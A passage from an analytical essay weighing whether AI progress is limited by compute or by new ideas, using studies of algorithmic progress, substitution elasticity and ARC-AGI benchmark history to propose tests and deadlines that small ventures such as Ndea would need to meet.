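The evidence for this is weaker than the precise multiples suggest. The largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 arithmetic operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to about 10^22. When they varied the gap between the two trends by a quarter in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they tested LSTMs far less thoroughly than the field has tuned Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

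Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how far dependence on scale could go. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms:

```
capability = min(A, T) x T
```

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T raises capability to 400.

But they also offer an explanation that favours Ndea. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and work at large scale was rewarded. Had compute been scarce, they might have looked for methods that work well with little of it. Ndea is searching for these neglected methods, though nobody knows whether any are as valuable as the Transformer.

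### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 inventions found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine used almost no compute because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only a short test.

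These figures look encouraging for a laboratory of 15 people, but they cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced each invention. Barnett could not count failed attempts, unpublished work or later tests at larger scale. Among inventions that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the typical invention in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Barnett counts every invention equally, while Gundlach and colleagues found that most contribute little, so many inventions that needed little compute may not add up to much progress.

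The Transformer is the best example of an important idea that took little compute to develop. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat them in under an hour and a half. But the 352-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023 assumes runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, over 300 times as many as the original experiments used. By 2025, frontier runs used 10^25 to 10^26 operations, at least 250,000 times as many.

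Barnett estimated the compute used to first demonstrate the Transformer, but nobody can do the same for reasoning models because too little is public about the compute developers use after the main training stage. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the compute. Ho thinks the same training would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. The reasoning training itself may have taken little compute, but researchers probably needed a large language model before they could see that it worked.

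Program synthesis could follow either pattern. The Neural Language Interpreter worked in small experiments on invented tasks, as the Transformer first worked on a single machine. But in the ARC-AGI experiments by Li and colleagues, a stronger language model improved program writing more than it improved direct prediction, which is closer to the history of reasoning models. If Ndea's method follows the Transformer's pattern, the company could demonstrate it on its own budget but might then need a richer partner to exploit it. If it follows the pattern of reasoning models, the right idea could still fail at a small laboratory.

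### Trading researchers for compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to the researchers (L) and research compute (K) that a laboratory combines to improve its algorithms:

```
research effort = [g x K^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-g) x L^((σ-1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))
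```

Here g sets the relative weight of compute. When σ is above 1, more or better research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on what researchers can achieve, however good they are. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^g × L^(1−g), which has no ceiling.

With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, research effort changes with labour as follows:

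| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

Suppose the 15 people at Ndea have such good ideas that they do the work of 1,500 ordinary researchers, as in the last row. A rival with 100 times Ndea's original labour and compute would reach 100 in every column. Ndea would achieve almost a third of the rival's research effort if σ is 2, but only a fiftieth if σ is 0.5.

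A high σ also helps rivals with more compute than Ndea, because compute can then replace researchers too. With σ at 2 and equal weights, a rival with ordinary staff and 100 times the compute would also reach 30.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If firms responded by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests they can easily substitute one for the other. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which implies that a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute would lead firms to use about six times as much compute per researcher.

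They then measured compute by how many experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest model. As models grew, each such experiment took more compute. On this measure σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations from four firms. They had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio matters only if it changed over time, and there is little reason to think it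 stayed constant. The version based on large experiments also has training compute on both sides of its equation, so its near-perfect fit to the data is weak support.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

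The low estimate of σ describes Ndea's position well if a new method has to be tested against the largest language models. It hardly applies if puzzles and short programs are enough to test the method, because 15 people can run plenty of experiments at that scale.

### When AI does the research

Large laboratories can also turn compute into research labour by running AI systems as researchers, which would weaken the advantage of a small team with good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would make progress accelerate, without more people or training compute, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines benchmark results into one score. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. It is based on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very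 likely too high.

The threshold assumes that algorithmic progress is threefold a year. If it were tenfold, as Ho guesses, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain, and the conclusion would reverse. Because the conclusion depends on which published estimate is used, it is a poor guide to which bottleneck the field faces.

Other recent models differ in whether they include bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute bottlenecks out of its model, so it cannot show how much they matter.

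AI agents may be better at improving existing methods than at finding new ones. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found easy improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that such agents will be less effective at breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments. Ndea is trying to make that kind of breakthrough, so automated research may threaten it less than it threatens companies that refine language models.

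### Why past averages cannot settle the question

Even a perfect estimate of algorithmic progress would not show whether compute or new ideas limit AI progress now. The studies average over a decade, but the current bottleneck depends on how much the next idea or the next data centre would add. If better methods supplied half of past growth, the next idea could still add far more or far less than the next data centre.

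Averages are also a poor guide to rare events, and the discovery of a missing paradigm would be one. If the Transformer was the only shift of its size in the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and such shifts arrive at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every four centuries to one every two years. The chance of another within five years could then be anywhere from 1% to 92%. Counting reasoning models as a second shift would raise the lower figure, but the range would remain wide.

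Extrapolated trends can easily miss the effect of a new idea. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend as of the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Their method dates an earlier acceleration to spring 2024, months before those models appeared, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. However, the method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

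Measured progress also depends on the baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large Transformers of one modern design improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but does not improve compared with ordinary Transformers. The historical rate could therefore be steady even if researchers had run out of new ideas and were still benefiting from an old one.

The studies also measure progress by the training compute saved on tests that neural networks already handle to some degree. A system that learned a new skill from three examples might barely affect that measure until it could compete across many benchmarks. Steady gains therefore do not show that the field needs no ideas beyond neural networks, and a slowdown might mean only that compute was growing more slowly.

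## What the ventures would have to show, and by when

Historical averages leave open which bottleneck AI faces now, so the most useful new evidence would be a demonstration by one of the ventures. The definition of an insight bottleneck compares two gains that the field could obtain in the same period. If F(ideas, compute) is the capability of the best system that a given set of ideas and amount of compute can produce, the gains are:

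```
gain from ideas   = F(old ideas + new ideas, old compute) - F(old ideas, old compute)
gain from compute = F(old ideas, old compute + new compute) - F(old ideas, old compute)
```

AI is at an insight bottleneck if the gain from ideas is larger.

A small venture can't measure either gain, because it lacks a frontier laboratory's compute. It can only show what its idea does with little compute on the tasks it tries. That result is relevant to the bottleneck only if the idea saves more compute than laboratories could add, works on tasks that nobody designed it for, and still helps at frontier scale. Outsiders must also be able to trust the measurement. No venture or benchmark body has adopted the thresholds proposed below, and several depend on estimates that may prove wrong.

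### New tasks for a frozen system

The venture should freeze its system, including any library it has built, before outsiders write the test tasks. Otherwise its developers may have prepared the system for the test, perhaps without meaning to. In the June 2024 podcast interview *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a score of 80% on ARC-AGI would put language models on track for AGI. Chollet answered that it would depend on how they reached it. If they had trained on millions of similar puzzles, the training data would overlap with the test, and he would still call the result memorisation.

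Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described a subtler problem in a later interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He suspects that researchers take inspiration from published tests when they choose what to train on, so models improve more on the tests than at real work.

The frozen system should do at least as well as the best frontier model at the time on 400 or more new tasks. Two equally good systems that each solve about 60% of tasks can differ by about 12 points by chance on 120 tasks, the size of the public ARC-AGI-2 set. On 400 tasks they can differ by about seven points, so a gap smaller than that should count as a tie.

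The frontier model should also fail about half the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's memory features, and if a venture's system matched that, the scores would not show which was more capable.

### All the compute, including what others paid for

The system should need no more than a hundredth of the frontier model's total compute. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, which compounds to 91-fold over three years. If growth slows to 3.3-fold a year, the rate for the world's stock of AI chips, the three-year increase would be 36-fold. A hundredfold saving would exceed either increase, provided that it holds at larger scale.

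The compute total has to include the training of any borrowed model. Suppose a venture uses 10^22 operations to train a guide for an open model that took 10^25 operations to train, and the combination ties with a frontier model that took 10^26. The venture's own training used a ten-thousandth of the frontier model's compute, but the total is about a tenth. If a large model wrote any of the training data, the total should also include at least the compute used to generate them.

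The total should also include running costs. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.07 cents of electricity per ARC-AGI-3 game, while Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. Ndea's founders define AGI as learning any human skill as efficiently as people do, so a hundredfold saving is a modest requirement by their own standard.

The frontier model in the comparison should be no more than six months old. MIRI estimates that ordinary progress reduces the compute needed to match an existing model 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Over six months, that is a four- to eightfold reduction, so the new idea would have to account for most of a hundredfold saving. If the frontier model were more than a year old, ordinary progress could account for nearly all of the saving.

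### Transfer without new primitives

Low compute use proves little if a system can do only one thing. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, roughly a seven-millionth of the compute in a frontier training run of 10^26 operations. One such network solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The designers built the two-dimensional layout of the puzzles into the network, and Cognizant does not suggest that such specialised models could replace frontier models on other tasks.

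It also wasn't program synthesis. The team had set out to train a network to guide an evolutionary search towards the right grid. That worked less well than they had hoped, and the model they had built to propose answers for the search became the main result.

To pass the transfer test, a venture's frozen system should match the frontier model in three domains other than puzzles and games. Outsiders should draw the domains by lot from a published list after the system is frozen, and at least one domain should involve noisy measurements with no exact rule. ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 has "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

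The venture's staff should spend no more than 40 hours per domain connecting the system to the new data. They could write code that reads a file format, but not new primitives for the subject. Because it is easy to argue about which code falls on which side, the test also needs a limit on hours, which outsiders can check. Forty hours should be enough to connect a general learner but too little to rebuild one by hand.

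Case and Danger present the equation-finding version of AlexNot as evidence that their symbolic method is general. This is the right kind of experiment, but it would show transfer only if the puzzle-solving version found the equations with no changes except to its input and output.

### A lead that survives more compute

The definition of an insight bottleneck concerns frontier capability, so an idea that helps only small systems doesn't count. The latent program network, for example, lost its lead over test-time training once both had enough compute.

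A venture should therefore test its system at five or more training budgets that span a factor of 1,000, alongside a neural baseline trained on the same data. Its lead over the baseline should be at least as large at the highest budget as at the lowest. A range this wide would have exposed the weakness of the latent program network, and training compute grows by the same factor in about four and a half years at the recent rate.

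Program search in particular could fail the scaling test because it needs so much compute. In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet called it "extremely compute inefficient", though he expected neural guidance to make it orders of magnitude more efficient. The test would show whether guidance achieves this gain for longer programs or only makes short ones quicker to find.

If the curve keeps rising, the field's bottleneck may shift to compute, because extra compute becomes more valuable once everyone has the idea. Sutskever likewise told Patel that when everyone works within one paradigm, compute becomes one of the big differences between companies.

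### Replication, then adoption

A team with no financial tie to the venture should be able to retrain the system and get a score within about five points of the original. Nguyen and Trinh's repeated runs of one contest entry had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so two runs of a similar system would differ by more than about five points only one time in 20. Retraining matters because testing the finished system can't confirm how much compute was used to train it.

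A venture could allow independent replication without publishing its method. An outside auditor could watch a training run on the venture's machines, record the compute and test the result on hidden tasks. This would be weaker evidence than open publication, because the auditor might miss knowledge built into the code, but far stronger than a self-reported score.

The final step is for a large laboratory to adopt the idea and get another large improvement. Sutskever told Patel that proving an idea doesn't require the largest computers, although building the best system does. He cited AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, which used two graphics chips. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only as people validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

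The adopting laboratory's next model should beat the existing trend by more than a year of extra compute would have brought, which is about 0.25 units at the frontier on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. The cleanest evidence would come from training two models with equal compute, one with the idea and one without. A jump measured only from outside the laboratory is weaker evidence, because Ho and colleagues' method often detected accelerations that had not happened.

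### What a borrowed frontier model can confirm

Harness companies such as Poetiq and Symbolica would automatically fail the compute test, since their systems run on the most expensive models in the world. Their results can still be evidence about the bottleneck, because adding a new method to a frontier model without changing its training comes close to measuring the gain from ideas in the definition. A small laboratory with its own learner can't make that measurement.

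The next step is to compare this gain with the gain from compute. A harness usually makes the model do more work, and Poetiq's multiplied the cost per puzzle by 38, so the fair baseline is the same model given the same budget for longer reasoning or more attempts. The gain from extra training compute is harder to isolate, but the developer's next model is a strict comparison because it normally combines more compute with better methods. A harness that removed more failures than the next model did, on new tasks in at least two domains, would be strong evidence that insight is the bottleneck.

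Symbolica's harness did not pass this test, since replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 removed more than twice as many failures as the harness did. That doesn't show that compute is the bottleneck, because much of Opus 4.6's improvement may have come from Anthropic's new ideas.

Even a harness that passed could not show that program synthesis works without a large neural network, or that a small laboratory could reach the frontier alone. The idea may also no longer depend on a separate harness once models write such tools themselves, as Astra did when ARC Prize let it run code.

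### How long a test stays useful

A venture's score on a test counts for less once frontier models have matched it with their usual methods. Each test is therefore useful for only a limited time, which the history of ARC-AGI helps to estimate.

| Benchmark | Release | Frontier models reach a high score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | o3, December 2024 | about five years |
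| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 84.6% by mid-2026 | about 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7% with a minimal harness, September 2026 | just over five months |

The five years for ARC-AGI-1 overstate how hard it was. Knoop told Patel that very few people in his network had heard of the benchmark when he began asking about it in 2023. ARC-AGI-2 got plenty of attention from the start. The Decoder reported in 2025 that models such as GPT-4.5 scored 0% on it and o3 scored 1 to 2%, and a year later it was nearly saturated.

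A new benchmark of this kind should therefore stay useful for five to 15 months. Chollet's forecast roughly fits this range. He expects AGI around the sixth or seventh version of ARC-AGI, perhaps by 2030. That would mean three or four new versions in the four years after the third, or one every 12 to 16 months.

A venture that misses the period can still show that it needs less compute, but that advantage is also temporary. At MIRI's catch-up rates, ordinary progress cuts the compute needed a hundredfold in 13 to 20 months. Astra reached its ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026, so matching them with a hundredth of the compute would be remarkable in early 2027 but might become unremarkable between October 2027 and May 2028.

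### One year, three years and 2030

Ndea can't reasonably pass every test at once, so the deadlines below start with results that a team of 15 could afford.

| Deadline | Evidence for an insight bottleneck | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A new learner matches Astra's 62.7% on newly made games with a hundredth of the compute, or keeps its lead over a neural baseline across a thousandfold range | A laboratory enlarges one model without changing its training recipe, and the larger version solves most of the new tasks that the smaller one failed |
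| End of 2029 | A frozen system ties with the best frontier model on 400 new tasks and in three further domains, within the compute limit, and outsiders reproduce it | Several well-funded attempts fail, while frontier models keep improving on new kinds of task mainly through added compute |
| End of 2030 | A large laboratory adopts the idea and beats the capability trend by more than a year's gain from compute | A large laboratory adopts the idea and gains little, or AGI arrives mainly through larger versions of existing models |

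Results in the first year would mostly show whether the method works at all. A university group could produce a thousandfold scaling curve on small problems, so it would be mildly discouraging if Ndea had not published one by the end of 2027, nearly three years after its launch. That would not refute the bet, since the company may have reasons for secrecy.

The three-year deadline matters most, because it gives a venture time to fix a system, have outsiders write tasks for it and arrange a replication. It may also be the last useful deadline. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal interview, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029 counting from October 2026.

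AGI by 2030 would not by itself vindicate Chollet, even though he gave that date. It would count against program synthesis if it came from a larger network that needs no explicit programs, and support it if it came from a frontier model that writes and tests programs. In the second case, identifying the bottleneck would require knowing whether the programs or the extra compute had made the difference.

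### What people on each side have said would change their minds

Chollet has come closest to naming a result that would count against his view. In 2024 he told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task unlike anything in its training data. He did not say how many cases that would take, or how anyone could establish that a task is new to a model trained on much of the internet, a difficulty Patel raised in the same conversation.

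In the spring of 2026 he made a claim that was easier to check. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra's results in September, ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI.

The foundation kept to what Chollet had said, but the result did not challenge the case for program synthesis. The foundation's analysis highlighted the symbolic shorthand in Astra's notes, so a believer in program synthesis could count Astra's success as support and its failure as proof that neural networks need help. For the next benchmark to test the bet on program synthesis as well as the models, Chollet would have to say in advance what kind of success would count against the bet.

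Knoop set no condition, but he told Patel that beating ARC-AGI would require new ideas and probably take years. About six months later o3, using plentiful compute, matched human performance on it, according to The Decoder. Knoop's forecast held only under the compute limits of his own contest, where the best private score in 2024 was 55.5%, far below the 85% target.

Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and told Patel that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Training runs would reach a hundred times their late-2025 size around the end of 2028 if they grew 4.5-fold a year, or in late 2029 if they grew 3.3-fold. He would be wrong if models built on the 2025 recipe generalised as reliably as people do at that scale.

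He also warned that commercial success would not settle the matter, since companies whose progress had stalled could still earn enormous revenue. He expects a system that learns like a person in five to 20 years, so he would not be surprised if no venture had one by 2030.

Hassabis thinks both ideas and compute are missing. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had worked out how to make AI learn continuously. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he named compute as the biggest bottleneck. A laboratory short of compute presumably has more ideas than it can test, but its head also has an interest in asking for more chips.

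Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports a February speech in which Hassabis said he would recognise AGI by its "true creativity", including the ability to pose the right scientific questions as well as answer them. He put AGI five to eight years away in that speech, and by October he had cut his estimate to two or three years. He has not said what would make him lengthen it.

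Sceptics of the bet have a better forecasting record on one point. In 2024 Patel said that friends expected laboratories to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years by rewarding chains of thought that reached correct answers. Chollet replied that this was the hard part, and that time would tell. OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months. But the sceptics have not said what a small laboratory would have to achieve to persuade them that compute matters less than they think.

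Investors have set no test either. GV's *Better Wings*, in which Alphabet's venture-capital arm explains why it backed Flapping Airplanes, predicts that the next leap will come from "a different approach altogether" but gives no threshold or date. It also notes that firms that fund the established laboratories are funding Flapping Airplanes. These firms are spreading their risk, so their investments are weak evidence of which side is right.

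### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much each outcome should change someone's opinion. Suppose someone gives the insight bottleneck a probability of 0.3. If it holds, they think the ventures have a 0.2 chance between them of producing a decisive result within three years, meaning one that passes the tests for new tasks, compute, transfer and replication. If it doesn't hold, they put the chance at 0.02, because a result could pass with an undetected flaw or come from an idea that works in the tested domains but not at the frontier. All three numbers are illustrative.

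Out of 1,000 such situations, 300 have an insight bottleneck, and 60 of those produce a decisive result. Of the other 700, 14 produce one. So 60 of the 74 situations with a decisive result have an insight bottleneck (81%), compared with 240 of the 926 without one (26%).

```
after success = (0.3 x 0.2) / (0.3 x 0.2 + 0.7 x 0.02) = 0.81
after silence = (0.3 x 0.8) / (0.3 x 0.8 + 0.7 x 0.98) = 0.26
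```

The lack of a decisive result lowers the estimate so little because success was unlikely in either case. If the probabilities stayed the same, the estimate would take about 13 years without a decisive result to fall from 0.3 to 0.15.

Other kinds of evidence would have different effects. The likelihoods in the last two rows are guesses too:

| Evidence | Chance if the insight bottleneck holds | Chance if it does not | New probability |
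|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive result | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| No decisive result | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| High self-reported score on public puzzles | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| A larger model with an unchanged recipe solves most of the new tasks it used to fail | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A high score on public puzzles barely matters, because ventures can produce one whichever bottleneck the field faces. The strongest evidence against the bet would have to come from the large laboratories. If a company published scores for a family of models that differ only in size, on tasks made after the models were trained, that would be a better test of whether insight is the bottleneck than several more years in which Ndea publishes nothing.

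### Objections to reading the results this way

A venture's success might show only that program search is useful, not that general intelligence requires program synthesis. To support the stronger claim, the venture would also have to give the same data and compute to a network that predicts answers directly, without search, and show that the network falls well short. Even then, somebody might later find a better network. Success would be better evidence that progress is limited by a lack of insight. If a new method improved frontier models more than a year's worth of extra compute would, it would show that they had been missing an idea, even if another idea could have done the same.

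But a venture's failure might show only that it had too little money. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, well over 100 times the total funding that company directories list for Ndea. Sutskever answered that large companies spread their research compute over many products and kinds of data, so the gap in compute for any one idea is smaller than it looks. His answer applies less to Ndea than to his own company, SSI, which has raised $3 billion.

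The compute for a first proof would be affordable. A hundredth of a 10^26-operation training run is 10^24 operations, or about 280,000 hours on one H100 at full speed. At 40% of full speed and a rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $2 million. Experiments might take nine times as much compute, as one estimate suggests they did at OpenAI in 2024, bringing the total to about $21 million. That is half of Ndea's reported funding before salaries, so the company could afford perhaps one serious attempt.

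One failed attempt would be weak evidence against the insight bottleneck, but ten would be stronger. If each had a one in ten chance of success when the bottleneck holds, and they failed for unrelated reasons, ten failures would lower the bottleneck's probability from 0.3 to about 0.13. Ventures that share a method would probably fail for the same reason, so ten failed versions of symbolic descent would be weaker evidence than the failure of ten different methods. Chollet thinks that large investments in neglected approaches such as genetic algorithms could produce comparable breakthroughs, according to Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, an automated summary of his 2026 podcast appearance. Until somebody makes those investments, the lack of results from these approaches is only weak evidence against his view.

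The hardest case to judge would be an idea that spreads within months, as Sutskever expects. He told Patel that when one company finds a better approach, its product will show rivals that something different is possible without revealing the method, and they will then try to figure it out. If Ndea demonstrated a new kind of learner in March and three large laboratories released much better models in September, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the laboratories had borrowed the idea, found it independently or trained larger networks.

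Whether insight is the bottleneck doesn't depend on who had the idea first. Rapid copying would even be good evidence that it is, if the copies brought gains that the same compute without the idea did not. But judging whether small ventures can find what large laboratories miss requires a record of who knew what and when. Ndea could create one by giving an independent body a sealed, dated description of its method before showing any results, to be opened once rivals had published theirs. This would cost almost nothing and keep the method secret in the meantime.
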